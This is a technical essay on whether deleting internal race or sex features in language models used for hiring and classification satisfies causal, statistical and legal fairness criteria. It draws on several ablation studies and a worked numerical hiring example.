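# Deleting an internal feature to remove bias: which causal fairness criteria does it meet?

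## What deleting a feature does, and what a causal fairness criterion asks

Feature ablation changes what a neural network does without retraining it. An engineer finds the part of the network's internal state that tracks some concept and overwrites that part with a fixed value every time the network runs. Researchers have tried this on race and sex in models that help make decisions about people, hoping that decisions computed without these concepts will be fair. Whether they are fair depends on the definition of fairness, which may be statistical, causal, or legal.

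In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés and recommend whom to interview. With a simple prompt, the models seemed even-handed. When the prompt included an employer's name and a description of its culture, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate. After Karvonen and Marks located and neutralised the representations of race and sex in four of the models, the differences fell below 2.5 points.

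Suppose an employer's engineer does the same, and a rejected applicant asks whether the model is now fair. The result above comes from a paired test, an audit that changes only a group cue such as the name and compares the two decisions. It supports only the conclusion that a different name on the same résumé would hardly have mattered. The applicant may also want to know whether both groups now get interviews at the same rate. She may wonder whether she would have got an interview had she been born into the other group, and so perhaps grown up at another address and gone to another school. If her address counted against her, she may ask whether it was acceptable to use it. Deleting the feature bears on each of these questions differently.

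### Internal features and how to overwrite them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. In a language model, they form one vector per layer for each word or piece of a word. An internal feature is a part of such a vector that tracks a recognisable concept.

The simplest feature to delete is a neuron, a single entry in the activation vector. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender stereotypes and factual gender mix in language models, works with neurons. More often the feature is a direction, a vector *u* of length one chosen so that the activation's component along *u* tends to be high for one group and low for the other. The feature can also be a unit in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set, in the hope that each unit will match a single concept.

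The match between a feature and a concept is often loose. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a unit in Google's Gemma 2 models that responds to mentions of Black identity in hospital notes, but also to incarceration and cocaine use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. That seems right here, because deleting "the race unit" also removes the unit's response to everything else.

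For a direction, the deletion itself is one line of arithmetic. Write *v* for the activation and *v · u* for its component along *u*. The edited activation is

*v′ = v − (v · u − c) u*

which leaves everything at right angles to *u* alone and sets the component along *u* to the constant *c*. Three choices of *c* are common.

According to *GKnow*, setting *c* to zero is the replacement reported most often in bias research. Zero is not necessarily neutral, because the component may normally be far from zero for everybody, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike anything they received in training. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing left some models unable to produce a valid answer. Setting *c* to the population mean avoids this by giving every applicant the average value. Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint between the two group means. The population mean equals this midpoint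 when the groups are the same size, but if one group makes up 80 per cent of the pool, the mean is close to that group's typical value.

Under any of the three, everybody gets the same value, so the overwritten component no longer distinguishes one applicant from another.

### A causal model of the world

A causal fairness criterion needs a description of how group membership affects people's lives. The standard form is a causal model, which *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes as a set of observed variables, unobserved background causes, and one equation per observed variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

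The invented hiring example that runs through all the later sections starts from such a model. It has a protected attribute *A*, meaning membership of a group that should not improperly affect the decision, and three things that an employer can observe:

- *A* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the advantaged group.
- *Q* = 50 + *A* + noise is a measure of qualification.
- *R* = 2*A* + noise is an index of the applicant's neighbourhood.
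- *N* = *A* is a name cue, which in this example matches the group perfectly.

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of *A*, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. On average, then, the advantaged group is one point ahead on qualification and two points ahead on neighbourhood. The equations specify how much difference group membership makes, but not the reasons for it, such as schools, housing or inherited money.

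An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Setting *R* to 3 gives every applicant a neighbourhood index of 3 and leaves their qualifications unchanged, with an average of 50.5. By contrast, selecting the applicants who already have an *R* of 3 gives a slightly higher average qualification, because about 56 per cent of them belong to the advantaged group. Neighbourhood itself has no effect on qualification in this model.

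A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular person whose record is already known. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe three steps. For an applicant from group 0 with *Q* = 53 and *R* = −2, the first step is to work out the background causes that must have produced the record, which are a noise of 3 in qualification and −2 in neighbourhood. The second is to replace the equation for *A* with *A* = 1. The third is to recompute everything downstream with the same noise, which gives the applicant *Q* = 54, *R* = 0 and the other group's name. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) summarises the principle as fixing the attribute and propagating the change to all its descendants in the graph.

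These calculations are only as accurate as the equations they use. Loftus and colleagues concede that nobody can in general test structural equations with unobserved causes, because different equations can fit the same data, and even the same experiments, while implying different counterfactuals. They argue that writing the equations down at least makes the assumptions about unfairness explicit, so other people can criticize them.

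A mediator is a variable that group membership affects and that in turn affects the decision. *Q* and *R* are both mediators if the employer's model uses them. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the group and that people judge to have no legitimate bearing on the decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) define a proxy as a descendant of *A* in the graph that someone has chosen to label as one, and they use the opposite label, "resolving variable", for a descendant of *A* whose influence people accept as non-discriminatory. In the example, the name is plainly a proxy and qualification is plainly relevant to the job. Neighbourhood could be given either label, and data can't settle which, because the choice depends on a judgement about what is legitimate.

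### Two graphs

A trained network's computational graph, the chain of calculations from input to output, is also a graph of causes and effects. Overwriting an activation is an intervention on that graph. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) say so explicitly in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, and they use the same notation that statisticians use for interventions on people and populations. The notation is correct for both, but sharing it makes it easy to confuse the two graphs.

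Several authors had distinguished changing a person from changing an algorithm's input before anyone edited activations for fairness. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use separate symbols for a person's true features and the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change an input without changing the person, and the effect on the output then concerns only "this technical input / output system". In one of their examples, two inputs always have the same value and the algorithm returns the first. The output predicts the second input perfectly, but changing the second input alone doesn't affect the output. Similarly, a hiring score can track race even if the calculation never uses race as an input.

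Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, separate a person's actual race from the model input that represents it. Changing the input is easy to define, but changing the person's race would probably also change their spouse, address and job. They consider this so far from the system under study that their framework rules it out. Loftus and colleagues include those consequences, because a disadvantage that reaches a person through their address is still one they did not choose. Both positions are coherent, but they answer different questions, and an engineer who reports that a model "no longer uses race" has answered at most the question about the system.

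To apply a causal criterion to a model's decisions, we have to join the two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues add the prediction to the causal model as a final node, with an arrow coming in from each of its inputs and none going out. Tang and colleagues warn against assuming that the prediction has the same causes as the real outcome. In their example, a basketball player's gender affects height, height determines position, and position determines points scored. A regression that takes gender, height and position as inputs has an arrow from each straight to its prediction, although gender and height have no direct arrows to points scored in the real process. Likewise, an applicant's address may affect her score even if it has nothing to do with how well she would do the job.

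Ablation cuts an edge in the computational graph inside that final node. It does not change how group membership affects schooling, address and name in the world. A causal fairness criterion concerns the whole causal route from a person's group to the decision about that person. The effect of an ablation on the criterion therefore depends on how much of the group's effect on the decision passed through the deleted feature, and the network alone is not enough to determine this.

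The study by Anderson and colleagues shows how the two graphs can be confused. Their model predicts urinary tract infections in children and reoffending by defendants, and it takes race as an input. For each person, they made one matching record by changing only the race entry, and another by having a language model also revise whatever race would plausibly have affected. The first kind of record addresses the technical system, while the second tries to address the people, which involves guesswork. They then split the effect of race into a direct and an indirect part, found that their edit had reduced mainly the direct part, and concluded that the gains did not come from effects that travel through features correlated with race. Their formulas do not support that conclusion, because the intermediate variable is the activation of one network layer, so "indirect" means "through that layer".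 Working out how much of the effect of race runs through a feature such as a defendant's prior offences requires the graph of the people.

In hiring, screening models usually receive no group label, so they compute their internal group feature from names, addresses and other cues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, removed names from résumés and found that language models could still classify ethnicity and gender from languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) above 0.9. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, also held the language entry constant. Their nine models still identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time on average, and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from under 9 per cent to 69 per cent, depending on the model.

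A model can recover the group without using it in its decisions. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening, with any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues did find systematic differences in outcomes, using other models and another applicant pool. Ablation's strength is that it intervenes on a feature, which is necessary to establish that the feature matters. Joshi and colleagues place ablation on the middle rung of a ladder that goes from association to intervention to counterfactual. Reading race off an activation shows an association, but if overwriting the activation changes the decision, that shows a causal influence within the model, on the inputs tested.

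### The hiring example in numbers

The employer's model in the running example takes *Q*, *R* and *N* as inputs and never receives *A*. From the name and the neighbourhood it computes an internal group feature,

*F* = 0.5*N* + 0.25*R*

and it then produces the score

*Q* + 2*F* + 0.5*R*.

The feature tracks the group, averaging 1 among advantaged applicants and 0 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The neighbourhood index enters the score both through *F* and directly. This is not unusual, because a network can compute a feature from an input and also use that input for something else.

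Advantaged applicants average 51 on *Q*, 1 on *F* and 2 on *R*, which gives an average score of 51 + 2 + 1 = 54. The others average 50, 0 and 0, for an average score of 50. The average gap between the groups is therefore 4 points. Because nothing in this model causes *A*, this gap is also the average effect of group membership on the score. Four routes contribute 1 point each.

| Route from group to score | Gap in the original score | Gap after deleting *F* |
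|---|---|---|
| Qualification, directly | 1 | 1 |
| Name, through *F* | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood, through *F* | 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood, directly | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

Now the engineer deletes the feature by fixing *F* at its population mean of 0.5, which is also the midpoint between the group means. The term 2*F* becomes 1 for everybody, and the score becomes

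*Q* + 0.5*R* + 1.

Advantaged applicants now average 51 + 1 + 1 = 53 and the others average 50 + 0 + 1 = 51, so a gap of 2 remains.

Zeroing *F* would have left the same gap, since any constant adds equally to both groups. But it would have lowered the average score from 52 to 51, so fewer people would clear a fixed cut-off. The engineer must not fill in a value that varies with the other inputs, such as the level of *F* expected given the applicant's neighbourhood, because that value would rise with *R* and carry group information back into the score. Janzing and colleagues similarly say that an analyst should average dropped inputs over the whole population, without conditioning on the inputs that remain.

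The deletion fully meets its own standard, because an auditor could swap the name on any application without changing the score. The remaining two points come from qualification and the direct use of neighbourhood, neither of which passed through *F*.

### The criteria

Whether a remaining gap of 2 is a fault depends on the criterion. Seven criteria appear below, two of them from United States discrimination law. The legal tests involve motives, justifications and exceptions that no formula captures, but Datta and colleagues argue that disparate impact is at its core about a statistical association between group and outcome, and disparate treatment is about causation.

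- Demographic parity holds when decisions have the same distribution in both groups.
- Equalised odds holds when, among people with the same true outcome, the model makes errors at the same rate in both groups.
- Counterfactual fairness holds when the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group, with all the consequences of the change included.
- Path-specific fairness holds when group membership has no effect on the decision along the routes that people judge unacceptable.
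- A model is free of proxy discrimination when changing a proxy, such as the name, would not change its decisions.
- Disparate impact is an unjustified, group-skewed effect of a practice that is neutral on its face.
- Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute.

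## How group features are found and deleted, and what the experiments measured

After deleting a group feature, some researchers run a paired test on the model's decisions. Some measure attribute recoverability, or how well an observer could still tell a person's group from the network's activations or outputs. Others compare accuracy between groups or count stereotyped answers to test questions. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and none of them directly measures counterfactual or path-specific fairness.

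### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks first tried four versions of an instruction not to discriminate, one of them three paragraphs long, but the gaps between groups remained. The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender cue changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

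They therefore edited the activations using affine concept editing, a four-step method that they applied for race and for gender at every layer.

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and on texts that signal the other, and average the activations over all texts and all token positions (a token is a word or piece of a word). This gives two mean vectors, *r₊* and *r₋*.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each entry of the difference by the standard deviation of that entry, and rescale the result to length one. This is the direction *u*.
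3. Find the midpoint between the two means along that direction, *b* = ½(*r₊ · u* + *r₋ · u*).
4. While the model screens applicants, replace the activation *v* at every layer and every token with the edited version below, where *u₁* and *b₁* belong to race and *u₂* and *b₂* to gender.

*v′ = v − (v · u₁ − b₁) u₁ − (v · u₂ − b₂) u₂*

The first step used short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, not real résumés, to find the directions.

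Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two entries, with group means (4, 1) and (2, 0) and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The difference between the means is (2, 1), and dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (1, 2). Moving everyone to the midpoint along (1, 2) shifts the group means to (3.6, 0.2) and (2.4, 0.8). The groups now match along that direction, but the first entry is still 1.2 higher on average in one group, so a simple classifier could use it to tell them apart. Without scaling, the two means would coincide, but Karvonen and Marks found that scaling reduced the loss of general ability in the Gemma-3 models. They aimed to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, a weaker goal than that of erasure methods such as LEACE, which make the group means identical.

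In the paired hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks submitted each of 111 real information technology résumés under names and pronouns that signalled different groups, then compared the share of "Yes" answers. Without employer details, the gaps in the four open models stayed below 2 percentage points. When the prompt included Meta's name, locations and culture page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Removing the diversity language from Meta's page left the bias in the commercial models about as large. Deleting the group features brought every gap in the four open models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1 point. This method needs access to activations, so the study has no corresponding result for the commercial models.

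In a further test, the résumés carried no names, and the only cue to race was a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, stood for Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse versions, and the edit removed most of the difference. This is still a paired test, but it is harder to interpret because, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college can also signal prestige and region. Their best evidence that race was at work is that the gap shrank when they deleted a race direction found in unrelated data with no college cues. The models' response to the college line therefore depended largely on whatever that direction tracks, which is probably race but need not be race alone.

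The loss of general ability varied by model. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and the share of applicants each model accepted when the prompt included realistic detail.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
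| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Bias correction can't fully explain the rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Raising one group to the other's rate moves the overall average by half the gap between them, so even a 12-point race gap and a 12-point gender gap together would add at most 12 points, and the observed rise is 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more likely to accept applicants from every group. A paired test doesn't detect such a shift because it compares two versions of the same application, and the edit makes both more likely to be accepted.

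### Race subspaces

Affine concept editing assumes that one direction per layer is enough to represent race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) allowed race to occupy a subspace of several hundred dimensions. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each applicant had a name suggesting one of four races and a few randomly drawn qualifications, such as grades, clubs and recommendation letters.

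To find the subspace, they used distributed alignment search, which works on pairs of applicants. After the model processes both profiles, the researchers replace the part of the second applicant's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the first applicant's activation, then let the model finish its decision on the second applicant. They compare this decision with the one the model makes when the second profile carries the first applicant's name. The search adjusts the subspace until the two decisions agree as often as possible. For Gemma, a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activation reached 85 per cent agreement on admissions and 84 per cent on hiring, both at the last token of the prompt.

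They then tried two ways of removing the race information. Averaging replaces each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races. Projection deletes the component. They measured bias with a paired test that used four versions of each applicant profile, one per race. For each profile, they took the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for accept, 0 for reject), then averaged it over all profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile is accepted under two races and rejected under the other two.

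On admissions, averaging cut Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75, and projection cut it to 2.60. Averaging also reversed the racial gap. Gemma had accepted 62 per cent of White applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, and afterwards it accepted 57.5 and 63 per cent. On hiring, averaging reduced the score only from 8.55 to 5.31. Projection reduced it to 0, but only by rejecting every applicant, as did deleting 500 dimensions at random. A paired result therefore means little without the acceptance rates. For LLaMA, the method reduced bias on admissions but not on hiring.

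Nguyen and Tan found weak transfer to new settings. Gemma's admissions subspace did work on hiring, where averaging lowered the score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41 per cent to about 4 per cent. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but overwriting the entire layer with its average lowered it almost as much, to 5.05, so little of the improvement was specific to the race subspace. Karvonen and Marks got much better transfer, from invented scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. This could be because their models were far larger, or because they edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer at the last token.

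The search and the score both rely on changing the applicant's name. The search finds whatever reproduces the effect of that change, and the score measures how much the change still affects the decision. The researchers also drew the qualifications at random, so race is unrelated to grades or experience in their data. In the causal model, the arrow from *A* to *Q* is missing, which leaves the name as the only route from race to decision. A paired test therefore captures the entire effect of group membership in these data, but it would not in a real applicant pool, where race and qualifications are related.

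### Deleting sparse-autoencoder units

Both methods so far start with a known attribute and look for its representation. An earlier method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts with a classifier's behaviour, and a person then decides which of the features that cause it are illegitimate. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT on a classifier that sorted short biographies into professors and nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly and nothing in the data steered the classifier towards profession. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

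The first step is circuit discovery, a search for the internal units that drive the output. For each sparse-autoencoder unit the researchers estimate an indirect effect,

*IE = m(x, with the unit set to 0) − m(x)*,

where *x* is a biography and *m* measures how badly the classifier does on it. Running the model once per unit would take too long. So they approximate the effect from gradients, that is, from how sensitive *m* is to small changes in the unit, averaged over ten values between the unit's actual activation and zero. Units with a large estimated effect form the circuit, which here had 67 members.

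Marks and colleagues then examined each of the 67 units, looking at the passages in a general text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, such as units that promote female-associated wording in biographies of women, and set these to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same skewed biographies with the 55 units still deleted.

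In 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues replaced the search with a faster one, CircuitLasso, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. CircuitLasso fits a linear classifier to the sparse-autoencoder units of a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero, and ranks the units by the size of their coefficients. This finds units by association, without intervening on the model. A person then picks out the gender-related units and sets them to zero, as before. On Gemma-2-9B, the search took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time for human inspection.

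Both teams tested on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The figures are percentages. "Gender" is the share of outputs that match the person's gender if one reads "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the profession accuracy in the group where it is lowest of the four.

| Model and classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
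|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso and retraining | 94.2 | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT and retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
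| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso and retraining | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns together give the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern and for people who don't. The original Pythia classifier was right for about 99 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24.5 per cent of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the figures were 92.5 and 84.5 per cent, and after retraining they were about 95 and 91 per cent. Most of the gender effect was therefore removed, but accuracy fell somewhat for the people it had favoured.

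Choosing units by human judgement worked well in this comparison. Marks and colleagues also deleted the 55 units that mattered most for predicting gender on the balanced data, which requires labels that SHIFT doesn't use, and worst-group accuracy was only 62.9 per cent. Deleting 55 individual neurons chosen the same way gave 41.5 per cent. Deletion alone looked less effective on the larger model, where worst-group accuracy stayed at or below 70 per cent until retraining. On Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues also tried concept bottleneck probing, a baseline that gives the classifier only measures of how similar the text is to each concept on a list. It reached 91.5 per cent in the worst group, matching the best deletion result.

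These experiments measured accuracy by group and how well gender could be recovered from the classifier's outputs. They did not test whether gender could still be recovered from the activations. They also did not include a paired test, in which the same biography appears once as a man's and once as a woman's.

### Removing bias while keeping recognition

Deleting everything that tracks gender could also destroy abilities that users want, such as recognising that a name is usually a woman's. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether bias can be removed from Gemma-2-9B without losing these abilities. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to each name in a list, which has a right answer for most names. They also asked it to do the same for lists of 41 professions, although no profession has a correct race or gender.

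They selected sparse-autoencoder units either by attribution, which picks the units with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks the units whose activity correlates with a particular group label. After setting the chosen units to zero, they measured accuracy on names. For professions, they measured how far the distribution of race or gender labels was from equal shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the shares are equal and grows as the answers concentrate on one group.

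Deleting the units that attribution had picked out on the name task reduced the gender skew across professions by 6.1 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on names. For race, the skew fell by 34.2 per cent and accuracy by 2.1 per cent. The model could still recognise race well, so the attribute remained recoverable, as intended, but the model applied racial stereotypes less in its answers about professions.

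But the results depended heavily on which units were deleted. Deleting only the units that both methods had selected could raise the race skew by more than 95 per cent. Even the successful race deletion made the answers more skewed for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter, and less skewed for others, including engineer and sheriff. Shan and Mueller ran the same test on the educational level that the model assigned to each profession, with US employment statistics as the reference. Deleting the units selected by attribution increased the skew by 75.5 per cent, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession. Deleting those selected by correlation reduced the skew by about 31 per cent.

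The top attribution units responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, with few explicit references to groups. The researchers interpret these as contextual stand-ins for stereotypes about competence. If that is right, deleting such units from a hiring model could also remove information about how an applicant writes, some of which may matter for the job. The study doesn't address this, since it measured recognition accuracy and the skew of stereotyped answers, and involved no applicants or decisions about people.

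### Fairness Pruning

Neurons are cheaper to search than sparse-autoencoder units, because nobody has to train an autoencoder first. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job. They ran each pair through the model and scored every neuron by

*average over pairs of |mean activation on the first prompt − mean activation on the second|*.

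They then set the top-scoring neurons to zero, at most 40 of them in any run. In Llama-3.2-1B, that is 40 out of 131,072.

The paired prompts served only to find the neurons. The experiments measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about members of different groups, and with its Spanish counterpart. BBQ has ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't settle the answer, and disambiguated versions that add the missing information. A positive bias score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that they lean against it.

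| Neurons set to zero, selected for religion | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Deleting five neurons in the smaller model improved results on one type of question and worsened them on the other, while deleting forty worsened both. In the larger model, deleting twenty reversed the direction of the disambiguated score. Some individual completions also improved while others got worse. With the same five neurons deleted, a police officer in one story searched a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him, but the neighbours in another story hated a Latino family they had only misidentified before.

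Martra and colleagues trace this to the absolute value in their formula. A neuron that reacts strongly to the group scores high whether it pushes the answer towards the stereotype or away from it, and deleting one that pushes away makes the bias worse. In the hiring example, suppose the network also contained a second feature that took a point off the score of every advantaged applicant. The gap between the groups would be 3 points, and deleting that feature would widen it to 4. An engineer who ranked features only by the size of their response to the group could not tell whether deleting one would narrow the gap or widen it.

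General ability barely changed, with the 1B model keeping on average 99.49 per cent of its benchmark scores. That is reassuring about side effects, but deleting only forty neurons should do little damage anyway.

### The paired test on the hiring example

In the hiring example, the applicant from group 0 with *Q* = 53 and *R* = −2 has an internal group feature *F* = −0.5. Her original score is 53 − 1 − 1 = 51. If the auditor changes only her name, *F* rises by 0.5 to 0 and her score becomes 52. After the engineer fixes *F* at 0.5, her score is 53 − 1 + 1 = 53 under either name. For every applicant, swapping the name changes the original score by 1 and does not change the ablated score.

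With an interview cut-off of 52, this applicant would have got an interview under only one of the two names before the deletion. If the auditor submitted the whole pool under both names, the interview rates would differ by about 6.8 percentage points before the deletion and not at all afterwards. The ablated model therefore passes the paired test, with a smaller remaining gap than any of the real models.

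The result depends on which cues the auditor changes. If she also changes the neighbourhood index from −2 to 0, the value it would have had if the applicant belonged to the other group, the original score rises by 3 points and the ablated score by 1. Counterfactual fairness requires changing the applicant's qualification as well, from 53 to 54, because it too would have been different. A paired test deliberately holds qualifications fixed, and none of the six studies above estimates the equations needed for the full counterfactual record.

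Path-specific fairness is closer to what a paired test measures. If the name is the only unacceptable route in the example, the criterion requires exactly that swapping names has zero effect. But that conclusion depends on the causal graph and on judging neighbourhood an acceptable consideration. Someone who judges neighbourhood unacceptable would fail the same model on the same test result. A zero can also result from two effects that cancel. The college line in Karvonen and Marks's test could in principle lower an applicant's chances through prestige and raise them through race, and the test would measure only the sum.

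Attribute recoverability does not determine whether a score meets a causal fairness criterion. After the deletion, *F* is the same for everyone, so nobody can tell the group from it, yet the score still differs between groups because of neighbourhood and qualification. If qualification is accepted as a legitimate route, a score equal to *Q* alone would satisfy path-specific fairness, even though it would carry some information about the group because advantaged applicants average a point higher.

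Accuracy by group compares people who have the same true outcome, such as women and men who are all professors. The balanced biographies contain equal numbers of each, so the comparison leaves out any effect of gender on who becomes a professor, which counterfactual fairness includes.

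## What deletion guarantees about group averages and error rates

With *F* fixed, the hiring model gives an applicant the same score under either name, but advantaged applicants still average 2 points more than the others. An engineer can also edit a whole layer of the network so that both groups have the same average activation. This makes the groups' average scores equal if the score is a linear function of that layer, but selection rates can still differ. If the groups differ in the outcome that the employer wants to predict, equalizing their average scores can also create a gap between members of the two groups who have the same outcome.

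### Two statistical criteria

Let *D* be the decision (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection) and *Y* the true outcome that it should track, such as whether the applicant would do the job well. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups:

*Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1)*

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as an alternative. It compares only people with the same true outcome:

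*Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)*, for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Both criteria extend to scores. A score meets demographic parity if its whole distribution is the same in both groups, and equalised odds if its distribution is the same in both groups among people with the same outcome. Any cut-off applied to both groups then meets the same criterion.

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. An employer can satisfy it by interviewing the qualified applicants from one group and an equal share of unqualified applicants from the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor but, like any comparison of accuracy by group, doesn't account for how people came to be qualified.

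In the hiring example, let *Q* be the true outcome, since the definition also works for numerical outcomes. The ablated score, *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1, fails both criteria. The two groups' average scores differ by 2 points. Among people with the same *Q*, the advantaged group still scores 1 point higher on average, because its neighbourhood index *R* averages 2 points higher and is multiplied by 0.5.

### Erasing the difference between group means

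Group membership is linearly guarded in a representation if no linear predictor can guess it with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (such as squared error or logistic loss). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when both groups have the same mean vector, or equivalently, when every linear score has the same average in both groups.

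If the group means are equal, any linear predictor has the same average output in both groups. Replacing its outputs with that average can't increase a convex loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ in some direction, adding a small linear term in that direction to the constant prediction lowers the logistic loss.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that achieves equal means while changing the representation as little as possible in mean squared distance:

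*r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)*

Here *x* is an activation and *μ* is the average activation over everybody. The matrix *W* "whitens" the data by rescaling and rotating them so that every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. The projection *P* keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with group membership. *W⁺* converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from *x*.

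With two groups, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let *d* be the difference between the group means and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

*r(x) = x − k(x) d*, where *k(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d*

Every activation moves along the line that joins the two group means. The number *k(x)* sets how far it moves and depends on how strongly the activation resembles one group or the other. If the groups are the same size, *k* averages +½ in one group and −½ in the other, which brings both means to *μ*.

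Feature deletion, by contrast, moves an activation only along the feature's direction *u*, so it guarantees equal group means only if the difference between them, *d*, lies along *u*. In the hiring model, the group difference in the three quantities (*Q*, *F*, *R*) is (1, 1, 2). Deleting *F* changes it to (1, 0, 2), whereas LEACE would change it to (0, 0, 0).

### What equal means leave open

Belrose and colleagues say that guarded representations give every linear predictor "statistical parity", which they define as equal average output across groups. Selection rates can still differ. Suppose scores average 52 in both groups and follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 in one group and 4 in the other. With a cut-off of 56, the employer interviews 2.3 per cent of the first group and 15.9 per cent of the second.

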